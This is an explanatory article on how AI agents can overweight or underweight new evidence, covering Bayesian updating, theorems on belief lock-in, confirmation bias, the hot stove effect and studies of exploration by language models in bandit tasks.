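# Overweighting and underweighting new evidence in AI agents: which error lasts longer, and how to design for it

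## What does it mean to overweight or underweight new evidence?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps. It runs a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command. It also gathers evidence about things nobody told it, such as whether a website is reliable, which of two fixes works, or what a particular user wants. Each piece of evidence should change the agent's beliefs by some amount. The agent overweights the evidence if it changes its beliefs by more than that amount, and underweights it if it changes them by less. Psychologists and economists have studied both errors for decades, mostly in people. Economists usually call them overreaction and underreaction.

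Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, specifies how much a piece of evidence should change an old belief.

### Bayes' rule and a weak signal

Suppose an agent has to judge whether a new version of a software library is faster than the old one. Before testing, it gives this claim a probability of 0.5, called its prior. It then runs a noisy speed test, which favours the new version 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The test favours the new version. What probability should the agent now give the claim?

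The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. A prior of 0.5 is odds of 1. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence speaks for the claim: how often such a result turns up if the claim is true, divided by how often it turns up if the claim is false. Here that is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

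posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior, the belief after the evidence, has odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.6.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On the log-odds scale, every favourable test adds 0.405 and every unfavourable one subtracts 0.405, wherever the agent started. Two favourable tests raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.69, and one of each leaves it unchanged. So for a signal like this, which errs equally often in both directions, only the difference between the two counts matters, and 2 favourable results out of 2 are exactly as strong as 51 out of 100. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a survey of the experiments on people, repeats an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that this equivalence feels odd.

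The Bayesian benchmark is the belief that Bayes' rule gives. It is a standard for how much an agent should change its belief in response to evidence, but meeting it does not guarantee that the belief is true. If the new version is slower, two tests in a row will still favour it 16% of the time, and an agent that updates correctly on both will end up 69% confident that it is faster.

### The size of an update

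A single number, the update weight *k*, describes how far an agent moves compared with the benchmark:

new belief = old belief + *k* × (Bayesian belief − old belief)

With *k* = 1 the agent follows Bayes' rule. After one favourable speed test, an agent with *k* = 2 moves to 0.7 instead of 0.6, and an agent with *k* = 0.5 moves to 0.55. The formula is rearranged from one in *Non-Bayesian Learning* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, 2010), which also proves that repeated overweighting can end in certainty about a falsehood. The original formula mixes the old belief with the Bayesian one, and *k* is 1 minus the weight on the old belief. The paper notes that overreaction has a limit, because the result must still be a probability. For the 60/40 signal, any *k* up to 3 gives a valid probability from every starting belief. From 0.5, *k* could be as high as 5, at which point one favourable test would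 make the agent certain.

Small differences in belief matter when a decision depends on a threshold. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example with an action that gains 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the claim's probability is above 0.6. Starting from 0.5, a Bayesian sees a signal, moves to 0.5625 and rightly declines. An agent with *k* = 2 moves to 0.625 and acts, at an expected loss of almost 2. Underweighting can cause the opposite mistake. When the signal justifies 0.625, an agent with *k* = 0.5 reaches only 0.5625 and passes up a good bet.

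Often the agent is tracking a quantity instead of judging a claim. It may keep a running estimate of how long a software build takes, say 20 minutes, and then see one that takes 30. The gain *g* is the share of that gap which one update closes:

new estimate = old estimate + *g* × (observation − old estimate)

A gain of 0.1 gives 21 minutes and a gain of 0.5 gives 25. Whether either gain is too high or too low depends on how much the agent already knows, how noisy the measurements are and whether the true build time changes. If the build time never changes, the measurements are equally noisy and the agent began with no idea, the best estimate is the plain average, so the correct gain is 1/2 for the second observation and 1/100 for the hundredth. An agent with a fixed gain of 0.1 therefore underweights the second observation (*k* = 0.2) and heavily overweights the hundredth (*k* = 10). It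 also forgets, since the influence of any one observation halves in about seven further updates. Forgetting is useful under drift, when the fact the agent is trying to learn changes over time, because old measurements go stale. The correct gain then stops shrinking towards zero.

### Four mistakes that look alike

"It overreacted to the latest result" can describe several different faults. Two of them come apart in a formula that Benjamin takes from the economist David Grether:

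log posterior odds = *c* × log likelihood ratio + *d* × log prior odds

Here *c* is the weight on the new signal, and *d* is the weight on what the agent believed before. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. An agent with *c* above 1 moves too far on each signal. If *d* is below 1, the agent discounts old evidence, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

Suppose earlier tests have brought the agent to 0.8, and another favourable one comes in. The Bayesian answer is 0.86. An agent with *c* = 2 goes to 0.9. An agent with *d* = 0.5 falls to 0.75, even though the new evidence favours the claim, because it has lost part of its original reason for the belief. Both agents put too much weight on the new evidence relative to the old, but Benjamin points out that the absolute weights matter too, because one can underweight the signal and the prior at the same time. On his reading of the experiments,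 people usually do.

(Like *k*, the weight *c* measures the size of the response to a signal, but it works on log-odds where *k* works on probabilities. Near even odds they hardly differ: *c* = 2 gives 0.69 where *k* = 2 gives 0.7.)

Counting correlated evidence twice is a different fault. Suppose the agent reads two web pages that report a favourable speed test, and the second copied the first. The correct belief is 0.6, but an agent that treats the pages as independent arrives at 0.69. It weighs each page correctly on its own, but wrongly assumes that the second could have reported a different result. A lower *k* would reduce the error, but it would also make the agent underweight evidence that really is independent, so it is better for the agent to know where each report came from.

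An agent can also misjudge how reliable a source is. If it mistakes the 60/40 test for an 80/20 test, it will move from 0.5 to 0.8 instead of 0.6. That is three times as far as it should move, even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly to what it believed about the test. Benjamin mentions models of financial markets in which traders overestimate the precision of their own information and so infer too much from it. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a good source as noise.

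A single update is seldom enough to tell these errors apart. An agent that moves from 0.5 to 0.69 may have given the signal double weight, counted a copy of it as new evidence, or treated a source that is right 60% of the time as if it were right 69% of the time. The test also can't show whether the agent discounts old evidence, because the prior log-odds at 0.5 are zero and discounting them changes nothing.

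### Conservatism in people

The psychologist Ward Edwards and his students began measuring these errors systematically in the 1960s. In his best-known example, one urn of poker chips is 70% red and another is 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. Most people put the probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but it is actually 97%.

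Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, reported three experiments in which people usually revised their probability estimates less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. The shortfall was smaller when each item of data was less informative. Edwards called this conservatism. His 1968 paper *Conservatism in human information processing* describes changes of opinion as orderly but "insufficient in amount". People needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should have changed them, which corresponds to a *c* between 0.2 and 0.5 in the notation above.

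Later work supports him on average. When Benjamin pooled problems of this type from 16 papers, the estimate of *c* was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. When people had only one signal to interpret, the underweighting was much milder, with an average of 0.70. This fits Edwards's view that people read each item correctly but combine them badly. It also fits Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people respond to the proportion of favourable signals and hardly at all to their number. In one of their problems, two thirds of the cards drawn supported a hypothesis, and the typical answer stayed at about 70% for samples of 6, 12 and 60 cards, while the correct answer rose from 80% to 99.9999%.

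In *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, Edwards (1966) proposed that people should judge only the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, and that a computer should multiply the ratios. In a large simulation, this division of labour was at least twice as efficient as the next-best system.

People sometimes overweight evidence too. Kahneman recalled that conservatism did not seem to fit the way people jump to conclusions in everyday life. Benjamin lists conditions in which people overweight evidence: when the two hypotheses predict nearly the same thing, when a signal agrees with what they already lean towards, or when it contradicts a very confident prior. He thinks the useful question is when each error occurs, and that seems the right question for machines as well.

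Edwards's conservatism was an unintentional error by his subjects. Conservative updating is underweighting that a designer builds into an agent on purpose. It applies only to beliefs, so an agent that updates conservatively can still be quick to take actions such as deleting files.

### What counts as a belief in a machine

Edwards could ask people for a probability, but he also had a definition that did not rely on asking. In the Air Force report, your probability for an event is what you would pay now for a trustworthy promise of one dollar if it happens. A system shows belief in this sense through what it states and does, so the idea can be applied to a language model without first settling whether the model has an inner life.

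It does require that the statements and the actions roughly agree. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of a medical diagnosis and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions carried some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

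In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred one degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. This number explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the held-out answers for highly capable models, and much less for weaker ones. A strong model's stated probability is thus a fair measure of its belief, but for a weak model it is safer to look at its decisions too. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs shift while it reasons, so the same model can hold different beliefs in different sessions.

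### Where an agent keeps what it learns

How long a belief lasts depends on where the agent stores it. Surveys such as *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguish between storage in the context, in an external memory and in the model's weights.

The context is the text a model can read while it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools. An update here adds text to the context. The model computes its next answer from the longer input, but nothing inside the model changes permanently. According to *Learning to Remember* (2026), the intermediate results that a model caches to save computation usually last no longer than the session either. Evidence can disappear even sooner, because many agents replace older text with a summary when a session grows long. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes this step as irreversible and often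 lossy.

Agent memory consists of records stored outside the model, often as plain text files, that later sessions read. An agent updates its memory by writing, editing or deleting a record. According to Anthropic's documentation, every session of its coding agent Claude Code starts with a fresh context, and the program then loads the first 200 lines (or 25 kilobytes) of an index of notes that the model wrote for itself. The notes stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them. The model can misweight evidence when it writes a note, or when a later session relies on that note too much or too little. For example, the note "the new version is faster" records a conclusion but omits that it rested on one 60/40 test. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns of a similar problem in larger stores, where summarising and merging can change whether old records still count as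 valid evidence.

Training sets the numbers inside a model, which are called its weights. An update is a further round of training, and it affects every later session without anyone having to look it up. Most deployed agents never update their weights. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, point out that such an agent starts each session with the same weights, however many notes it has collected.

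One exception is Cursor's coding model Composer, which the company retrains on its users' reactions (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Each cycle turns billions of tokens of recent use into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and can deploy a new version as little as five hours after the last. In this kind of online fine-tuning, the size of each training step plays a part loosely like the gain *g*, though an engineer couldn't read "the build takes 20 minutes" off any single weight. A lesson spread across the weights is much harder to trace to the evidence behind it, or to delete, than a note in a file.

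## Why can overweighting lock in a false belief when underweighting only delays a true one?

A misleading speed test does little harm to an agent that will run a thousand more, provided the later results can correct its effect. That depends on what happens when the agent makes the same updating error every time. Epstein and colleagues analysed this for the rule with the update weight *k*, under conditions that favour the agent. The agent considers a list of hypotheses, one of which is exactly true, and initially gives the true one a nonzero probability. The observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. They keep coming whatever the agent believes, and nobody selects them to mislead it.

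In the long run, the agent's belief may settle on the truth, settle on a falsehood, or keep swinging between hypotheses for as long as data arrive. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, call these outcomes correct, incorrect and cyclical learning. Incorrect learning is lock-in, because more data of the same kind will not correct the belief. Under the conditions above, an agent that follows Bayes' rule always ends up making accurate forecasts.

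### The theorem

Epstein and colleagues judge an agent by its forecasts. It has learned if the probability it gives to each possible next observation approaches the true probability. Their theorem has four parts:

- (a) If *k* is never above 1, stays above some positive minimum, and is fixed before the agent sees each new signal, the forecasts become accurate with probability 1.
- (b) If *k* is fixed before each signal but may be above 1 at some times and below 1 at others, the forecasts become accurate with a probability greater than zero.
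- (c) There are cases in which an agent with a constant *k* above 1 has a positive probability of ending up with the forecasts of a false hypothesis.
- (d) There are also cases in which an agent that never overweights anything has a positive probability of ending up with false forecasts, because its *k* depends on what the new signal says.

So an agent will eventually reach the true belief if it gives every signal half its proper weight, but it may not if it gives every signal several times its proper weight. Part (d) is a serious exception, though, that covers a very common kind of bias.

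### Drift against volatility

Suppose the new version of the library is faster, and each test favours it 60% of the time. The agent's belief in the truth then rises on average with every test, whatever the value of *k*. Starting from 0.5, a Bayesian moves to 0.6 with 60% probability or 0.4 with 40% probability, for an average of 0.52. An agent with *k* = 2 moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with the same probabilities, for an average of 0.54.

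By the martingale convergence theorem, a quantity that rises on average but can never exceed 1 has to settle somewhere. With two hypotheses, it can only settle at 0 or 1, because the next test would move it from any value in between. The upward drift is larger at *k* = 2, which seems to favor overweighting, so we still need to explain why an overweighting agent would ever settle at 0.

But the average belief is a poor guide to what usually happens. When an agent's belief in the truth is tiny, say one in a million, each test result multiplies it by a nearly fixed factor. With *k* = 2, a favourable test doubles the belief and an unfavourable one cuts it to a third. Five typical tests, three favourable and two unfavourable, multiply it by 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 8/9, so the belief usually shrinks even though the evidence is mostly right. The same five tests multiply a Bayesian's tiny belief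 by 1.5, and that of an agent with *k* = 0.5 by 1.36. With *k* = 2, the average across agents still grows by a third per test, but only because a few agents have long lucky streaks.

Logarithms turn this into a rate. When belief in the truth is near 0, its expected log growth per test is

0.6 ln(1 + *k*/2) + 0.4 ln(1 − *k*/3)

Near certainty of the truth, the thing to watch is the agent's remaining doubt. A favourable test multiplies it by 1 − *k*/3 and an unfavourable one by 1 + *k*/2, so the doubt shrinks at an expected rate of

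−0.6 ln(1 − *k*/3) − 0.4 ln(1 + *k*/2)

| Update weight *k* | Growth of a tiny belief in the truth, per test | Shrinkage of a tiny doubt about the truth, per test | Tests needed to cut a tiny doubt tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.0008 | about 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.020 | 114 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 0.059 | 0.192 | 12 |
| 2 | −0.024 | 0.382 | 6 |

A tiny true belief grows fastest at *k* = 1 and shrinks once *k* exceeds about 1.9. The upward drift increases roughly in proportion to *k*, but the loss from volatility increases roughly with *k* squared, so the loss exceeds the drift when *k* is large enough. Lowering *k* below 1 reduces the loss faster than the drift, so the belief still grows, but more slowly.

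Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, give a short proof that underweighting at a constant rate is safe. An underweighting agent's new belief is a weighted average of its old belief and the Bayesian one, with weight *k* on the Bayesian one. The logarithm of a weighted average is at least as large as the same weighted average of the logarithms, so the expected log growth of the true belief is at least *k* times that of a Bayesian with the same starting belief, which is never negative. An overweighting agent moves past the Bayesian belief, so its new belief is no longer an average of the two and the guarantee no longer holds.

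The table also shows how long "only a delay" can be. Half weight makes the last stretch four times as slow, and a tenth of the weight makes it about a hundred times as slow. Escaping from a false belief costs less: at *k* = 0.5, a tiny belief in the truth still grows at three quarters of the Bayesian speed. (The very quick convergence at *k* = 2 isn't a pure gain either. Some of it is confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.)

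When an agent overweights new evidence, the order of the results can change its final belief. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and sees three unfavourable tests followed by three favourable ones drops to 0.23 and returns to exactly 0.5. An agent with *k* = 2 drops to 0.06 and returns only to 0.35. If the favourable tests come first, it ends at 0.65. The first few results can dominate because they push the agent's belief to an extreme, where a test that agrees with that belief moves its log-odds further than a test that disagrees.

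### How likely is lock-in?

To prove part (c), Epstein and colleagues use a fair coin. The agent thinks the coin is either fair or comes up heads with some lower probability, such as 0.4, and it updates with a constant *k* above 2. (With 0.4 as the alternative, their conditions allow any *k* between 2 and 5.)

The original proof put the probability of lock-in at one half or more, but Kim-Sau Chung found a problem with it. Each toss changes the logarithm of the agent's belief by one of two amounts. The proof treated those amounts as depending only on the toss's position in the sequence, when they depend on all the earlier tosses. The published correction repairs the theorem but withdraws the stronger claim, proving only that the probability is greater than zero. The body of the article still includes the statement that the probability of false forecasts may exceed 0.5.

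The upward drift limits the risk of locking in a false belief. With two hypotheses, the average belief in the truth never falls below its starting value, and every agent's belief ends at 0 or 1. The share of agents that find the truth is therefore at least the probability they first gave it. If they start at 0.5, at most half of them can lock in the false belief.

The actual figures for the speed test are lower. In a numerical solution of the example starting from 0.5, about 4% of agents with *k* = 2 end up locked in, as do about a quarter of those with *k* = 3. At the extreme value of *k* = 5, the first test makes every agent certain, and 40% of the time the agent is certain of the wrong answer. Lock-in is also slow at *k* = 2. The downward pull of 0.024 per test is small compared with the jumps that single tests cause, so an agent can spend hundreds of tests close to 0 and still recover.

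Epstein and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that overreaction can lead to false forecasts in the long run only when it exceeds some threshold. This is true in the speed test, where the threshold is *k* ≈ 1.9. Bohren and Hauser show why. For a broad class of models with two possible states, which includes Epstein and colleagues' updating rule, they show that an agent's long-run beliefs depend on how its beliefs move when it is nearly certain. The agent can end up certain of a state only if beliefs near that certainty tend to move towards it. When *k* is below 1.9, an agent that is almost certain of the false state tends to regain belief in the true one, so it can't stay wrong. When *k* is above 1.9, beliefs near either certainty tend to move towards it, so the agent can become certain of the false state.

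The threshold depends on the evidence, and falls to about 1.6 when a test is right 70% of the time instead of 60%. Reaching either threshold still takes a large error, so an agent that moves 20% too far on every speed test will be overconfident along the way but will not get stuck.

### When the weight depends on what the signal says

Underweighting is safe only if the agent fixes the weight before it sees the signal. Epstein and colleagues use the fair coin again to show why. Their agent follows Bayes' rule when the coin comes up tails. When the coin comes up heads, which is evidence that it is fair, the agent updates less than it should. The agent never overweights evidence, but it can still become certain that the coin is biased.

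The speed test makes the size of the effect clear. Suppose the agent gives full weight to results against the new version, and a lower weight *k* to results in its favour. A tiny belief in the truth now grows at 0.6 ln(1 + *k*/2) + 0.4 ln(2/3) per test, which is negative if *k* is below 0.62. Doubt about the truth, on the other hand, grows near certainty if *k* is below 0.71. This gives three ranges:

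- With *k* above 0.71, the agent always finds the truth.
- With *k* between 0.62 and 0.71, both certainties repel it, and it never settles.
- With *k* below 0.62, it always ends up certain of the falsehood.

An agent that gives half weight to good news about the new version is therefore worse off in the long run than one that gives all evidence double weight, which gets stuck only 4% of the time. Bohren and Hauser find the same sequence in a model of partisan bias, in which people slant information towards one answer and learn partly from other people's choices. People with mild bias still reach the truth, those with intermediate bias never settle on an answer, and those with severe bias settle on the wrong one.

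With confirmation bias, the direction of the slant depends on what the agent currently believes. If the agent gives full weight to results that agree with its current leaning and less than 0.62 of the proper weight to results that disagree, it may become certain of the truth or lock in a falsehood. If it instead gives full weight to results that disagree and less than 0.71 of the proper weight to results that agree, it never settles. Applying the same discount in both directions protects an underweighting agent, which then finds the truth however heavy the discount.

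*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a stronger form of the bias. Its agent starts undecided between two hypotheses. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis it currently favours, the agent misreads the signal as support with a fixed probability. It is unaware of this and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. This goes beyond underweighting, because a misread signal moves the agent in the wrong direction. It is a case of entrenchment, a tendency to move further in the direction one already leans, regardless of the evidence.

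Their main result is that such an agent can become nearly certain of a falsehood even with infinite evidence, if the bias is severe or the individual signals are weak. In the 60/40 speed test, the bias doesn't have to be severe. An agent that wrongly believes the new version is slower should see 60% of the results contradict it. If it misreads a sixth of those as support, it perceives an even split, and its belief doesn't tend to correct itself. If it misreads more, the false belief tends to grow. An agent that misreads a quarter of the contrary results has a 17.5% chance of locking in the falsehood. With an 80/20 test, lock-in is possible only if the agent misreads more than three eighths of the contrary results.

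Rabin and Schrag cite a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper as evidence that people misread information to fit their beliefs. The experiment gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same studies of whether it deters crime, and both groups came away holding their original views more strongly. Rabin and Schrag distinguish this from ignoring new evidence after making up one's mind, which is compatible with Bayesian reasoning if paying attention takes effort. Misreading the evidence makes an agent more confident in its error, whereas ignoring the evidence only preserves the error.

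The model also implies that if the bias is severe, an observer who knows about it but sees only the agent's belief should sometimes bet on the hypothesis the agent considers less likely. Suppose the agent narrowly favours one hypothesis after a long run of mixed results. It will have counted some contrary evidence as support, so most of the true signals may well have pointed the other way.

### Other forms of overweighting

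The update weight *k* is only one way to describe an agent that overweights new evidence, and the long-run results depend heavily on which description is right.

Bohren and Hauser study an agent that counts each signal several times. This multiplies every log likelihood ratio by a constant, the weight *c* in Grether's formula. Near even odds, *c* = 2 and *k* = 2 are almost impossible to tell apart. But an agent with *c* = 2, or even *c* = 20, always finds the truth as long as it keeps observing new signals directly.

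On the log-odds scale, only the difference between the numbers of favourable and unfavourable tests matters. If the new version is faster, favourable tests outnumber unfavourable ones in the long run, and multiplying the difference by a constant *c* can't change its sign. Three favourable and two unfavourable tests multiply a tiny belief in the truth by 2.25 at *c* = 2, but by only 8/9 at *k* = 2. Extreme beliefs resist contrary evidence with *k* but not with *c*.

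An agent with a high *c* is still badly overconfident in the meantime. After two misleading tests in a row, an agent with *c* = 2 is 84% sure of the falsehood, while a Bayesian would be 69% sure. It recovers only if it keeps testing, and at 84% it may decide it has no reason to.

Bohren and Hauser also find that this form of overweighting, harmless when agents learn from the signals themselves, becomes harmful when they learn from one another's choices instead. In their example, people choose among four actions that range from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other. When nearly everyone is confident in one answer, an action that strongly favours the other is rare and surprising, and observers overreact to it more than to another confirmation. If enough people learn from others and the overreaction is strong enough, it keeps pulling beliefs away from certainty, even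 about the truth, and the group never settles on an answer.

The choice between *c* and *k* matters for underweighting too. An agent with *c* = 0.5 needs twice as many tests as a Bayesian to reach a given level of confidence. Near certainty, an agent with *k* = 0.5 needs four times as many. At 0.1, the slowdown is tenfold for *c* and about a hundredfold for *k*. Bervoets and colleagues describe the two rules as underreacting on different scales, one logarithmic and one linear, with the linear rule underreacting more.

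Epstein and colleagues describe another form of overweighting that does no lasting harm. At each step, their agent mixes the Bayesian belief with full confidence in whatever hypothesis exactly matches the observed frequencies. After seven favourable tests out of ten, for example, it would put extra weight on the hypothesis that the success rate is precisely 70%. Ten tests are too few to justify that, but as tests accumulate, the observed frequencies approach the true ones, and so do the agent's forecasts.

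Base-rate neglect is a different error, the discounting of old evidence. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) assumes that an agent discounts its existing belief at every update, so older evidence is discounted repeatedly. If the agent keeps 90% of its old log-odds each time, a speed test counts fully when it arrives, 90% after one more test, 81% after two, and 35% after ten.

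Such an agent never settles, because it retains no more than ten tests' worth of evidence. Even an unbroken series of favourable results could not raise its probability above 98.3%. Its log-odds average about 0.81, which corresponds to a probability of only 69% for the truth. Single results keep moving it around that level, and even after a million tests it still leans the wrong way roughly a fifth of the time.

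Experiments suggest that people have a weakness of about this size. Benjamin and colleagues cite a pooled estimate in which people keep 88% of their previous log-odds and give new signals 53% of their proper weight. An agent with those settings could never become more than 86% sure from speed tests alone, and would lean the wrong way about 21% of the time. Underweighting new signals doesn't lower that 21%, because it shrinks the swings in the agent's belief and its average lean towards the truth by the same factor.

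When the world changes over time, it is correct to discount old evidence somewhat, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that the right rate depends on how fast the world changes. Their agent's rate depends on how fast data arrive, so if it runs twice as many tests a day, it discounts old results twice as fast.

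## What changes when an agent's beliefs decide what it observes next?

The results so far assume that speed tests keep coming whatever the agent believes. In practice, an agent has to run the tests itself. Once it decides that the new library is slower, it goes back to the old one and gets no more evidence about the new one. If the decision was wrong, the mistake can be permanent even if the agent follows Bayes' rule exactly.

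Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Learners repeat whatever has worked, so they are biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against new and risky options. A person or a company can therefore look risk-averse or resistant to change without disliking either.

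An agent whose beliefs decide what it observes next tends to underrate its options. It keeps choosing an option it overrates, and the disappointing results lower its estimate, but it avoids an option it underrates, so that estimate never changes. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the same bias arises when the agent samples an option less instead of avoiding it completely. In his example, an option's payoffs average zero, and a learner samples it twice. It takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero, but only one more if they averaged below. A first average of +1 then shrinks to about 0.17, because the ten new results outweigh it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Across many learners, the final estimate is on average 0.14 standard deviations too low, and 59% of them underrate the option, even though each one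 simply averages the payoffs it saw.

This bias grows with the spread of the payoffs, which is one reason risky options fare badly. A constant gain produces a similar bias. Bayesian learners do better because their beliefs are right on average, but in the standard case with bell-shaped distributions, most of them still end up with an estimate that is too low.

### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two ways of repairing a failing build. The safe fix is worth 0.5 every time, and the agent knows this. The risky fix is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it succeeds 70% of the time. The agent starts by correctly estimating the risky fix's average value at 0.7. It always picks the fix with the higher estimated value, and picks the risky one if they tie.

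With a constant gain of 0.5, one failure halves the estimate, which always takes it below 0.5, so the agent abandons the risky fix for good the first time it fails. Because the fix fails 30% of the time, this happens after 3.3 tries on average. A lower constant gain only delays it. At a gain of 0.1, seven failures in a row take any estimate below 0.5, and the fix will eventually fail seven times in a row.

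Now suppose the agent averages all its evidence, with its prior counting as one observation. Its estimate falls below 0.5 as soon as failures outnumber successes. Let *x* be the chance that this ever happens. Either the first try fails, or it succeeds and failures must then gain two on successes, one to draw level and one to take the lead. So *x* = 0.3 + 0.7*x*², which gives *x* = 3/7, or 43%. If the prior counts as ten observations, failures have to lead by five, which has probability (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%.

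Bayes' rule prescribes this kind of averaging for a standard type of prior (a beta distribution). So the 43% comes from correct updating combined with always taking the option that looks best.

If the risky fix really succeeds only 30% of the time, the starting estimate of 0.7 is far too optimistic, and every version of the agent finds out:

| How the agent updates | Chance of abandoning a fix that succeeds 70% of the time | Average tries before abandoning a fix that succeeds 30% of the time |
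|---|---|---|
| Constant gain of 0.5 | 100% | 1.4 |
| Averaging, prior counts as 1 observation | 43% | 2.5 |
| Averaging, prior counts as 10 observations | 1.4% | 12.5 |

Each try of the bad fix yields 0.2 less than the safe one, so even the slowest agent loses only 2.5 in total. An agent that wrongly abandons the good fix loses 0.2 at every later choice, indefinitely. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower or less precise adaptation protects good options from early rejection but also prolongs the use of poor ones.

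The heavy prior helps here only because it starts on the right side of 0.5. If the agent's estimate for the risky fix starts at 0.4, it never tries the fix, however light the prior. The prior's weight starts to matter when something forces a trial, such as a user who insists on the risky fix. If the prior counts as one observation, a single success raises the estimate to 0.7 and the agent keeps choosing the fix by itself. If the prior counts as ten, successes must outnumber failures by two before it does so. An agent that treats its prior knowledge as worth ten observations when it is worth one heavily underweights its first result (*k* = 0.18). It may need several forced trials to correct its error, and it keeps the error forever if nobody forces any, so underweighting can do more than delay the correction.

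A larger simulation, *Cautious Exploitation*, in *Organization Science*, gave agents 100 options and 100 rounds, and set every starting estimate at the options' average of 0.5. Agents did best with a constant gain of 0.1, the lowest in the simulation, when they always chose the option with the highest estimate. They earned about 21% less than they would have by choosing the best option throughout, compared with about 32% less for agents with a gain of 1. The slow learners tried only seven or eight options and were more likely to get stuck on a mediocre one, but they earned more overall because they kept choosing good options through runs of bad luck. That advantage depends on noise. When a single try reveals an option's value, agents don't have to wait out bad luck, and deliberate exploration matters more.

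### What exploration costs

Exploration means choosing an option for the information it will give. In the simplest version, the agent has a one in twenty chance at each choice of taking the fix that currently looks worse. This lets agents escape both traps. An averaging agent that gave up on the risky fix still gets occasional results from it, and its estimate rises back towards 0.7. The agent that started at 0.4 also comes to prefer the risky fix, after about 50 choices if its prior counts as one observation and about 100 if it counts as ten.

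An agent that explores at this rate still takes the worse fix one time in twenty after it has learned which is better, so it loses 0.01 per choice. This is well worth it for the agent that starts at 0.7 with a light prior, which would otherwise lose an average of 0.086 per choice to lock-in (43% of 0.2). The agent with the heavy prior would lose only 0.003 per choice to lock-in, so exploring at this rate loses more than it saves. But that is true only because its starting estimate happens to be right, which the agent can't know without exploring.

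Exploration doesn't correct overweighting, though. An agent with a constant gain of 0.5 returns to the risky fix after one lucky trial and leaves it at the next failure. On average it prefers the risky fix for three or four choices, then the safe fix for about 29. The safe fix is the worse option, so the agent prefers the wrong one roughly nine tenths of the time.

Better methods explore less as they learn. The usual yardstick in experiments is the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which adds a bonus to each option's average result and picks the highest total. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, write the bonus as

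*C* × √(log *t* / *N*)

where *t* is the number of choices so far, *N* is how often the agent has tried this option, and *C* is a constant. The bonus shrinks with each try and grows slowly while the agent ignores the option. No option stays abandoned forever, but return visits become rarer and the cost per choice falls.

### Language models in bandit experiments

In a bandit experiment, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Researchers score the player by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

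*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a task with 50 successive choices among ten options. The two larger models tried 65% of the options and the smallest tried 40%, but all three tried only about 25% when they answered without reasoning first. They settled on the best of the few options they had seen and hardly tried anything new after about ten choices. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also had a frequency bias: when one option filled its history, it chose that option 96% of the time, even if the payoff was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy. When asked to work out the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule before each choice, it identified the right option 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose the right option only 21% of the time and the best option it had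 already tried 58% of the time.

Early commitment persists in larger models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to commit to one peer within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one. Preferring the worse peer is an understandable mistake, since even after each peer had answered 25 questions, the worse one would be ahead about a fifth of the time. The models' more revealing mistake was to stop checking the other peer when they had so little evidence.

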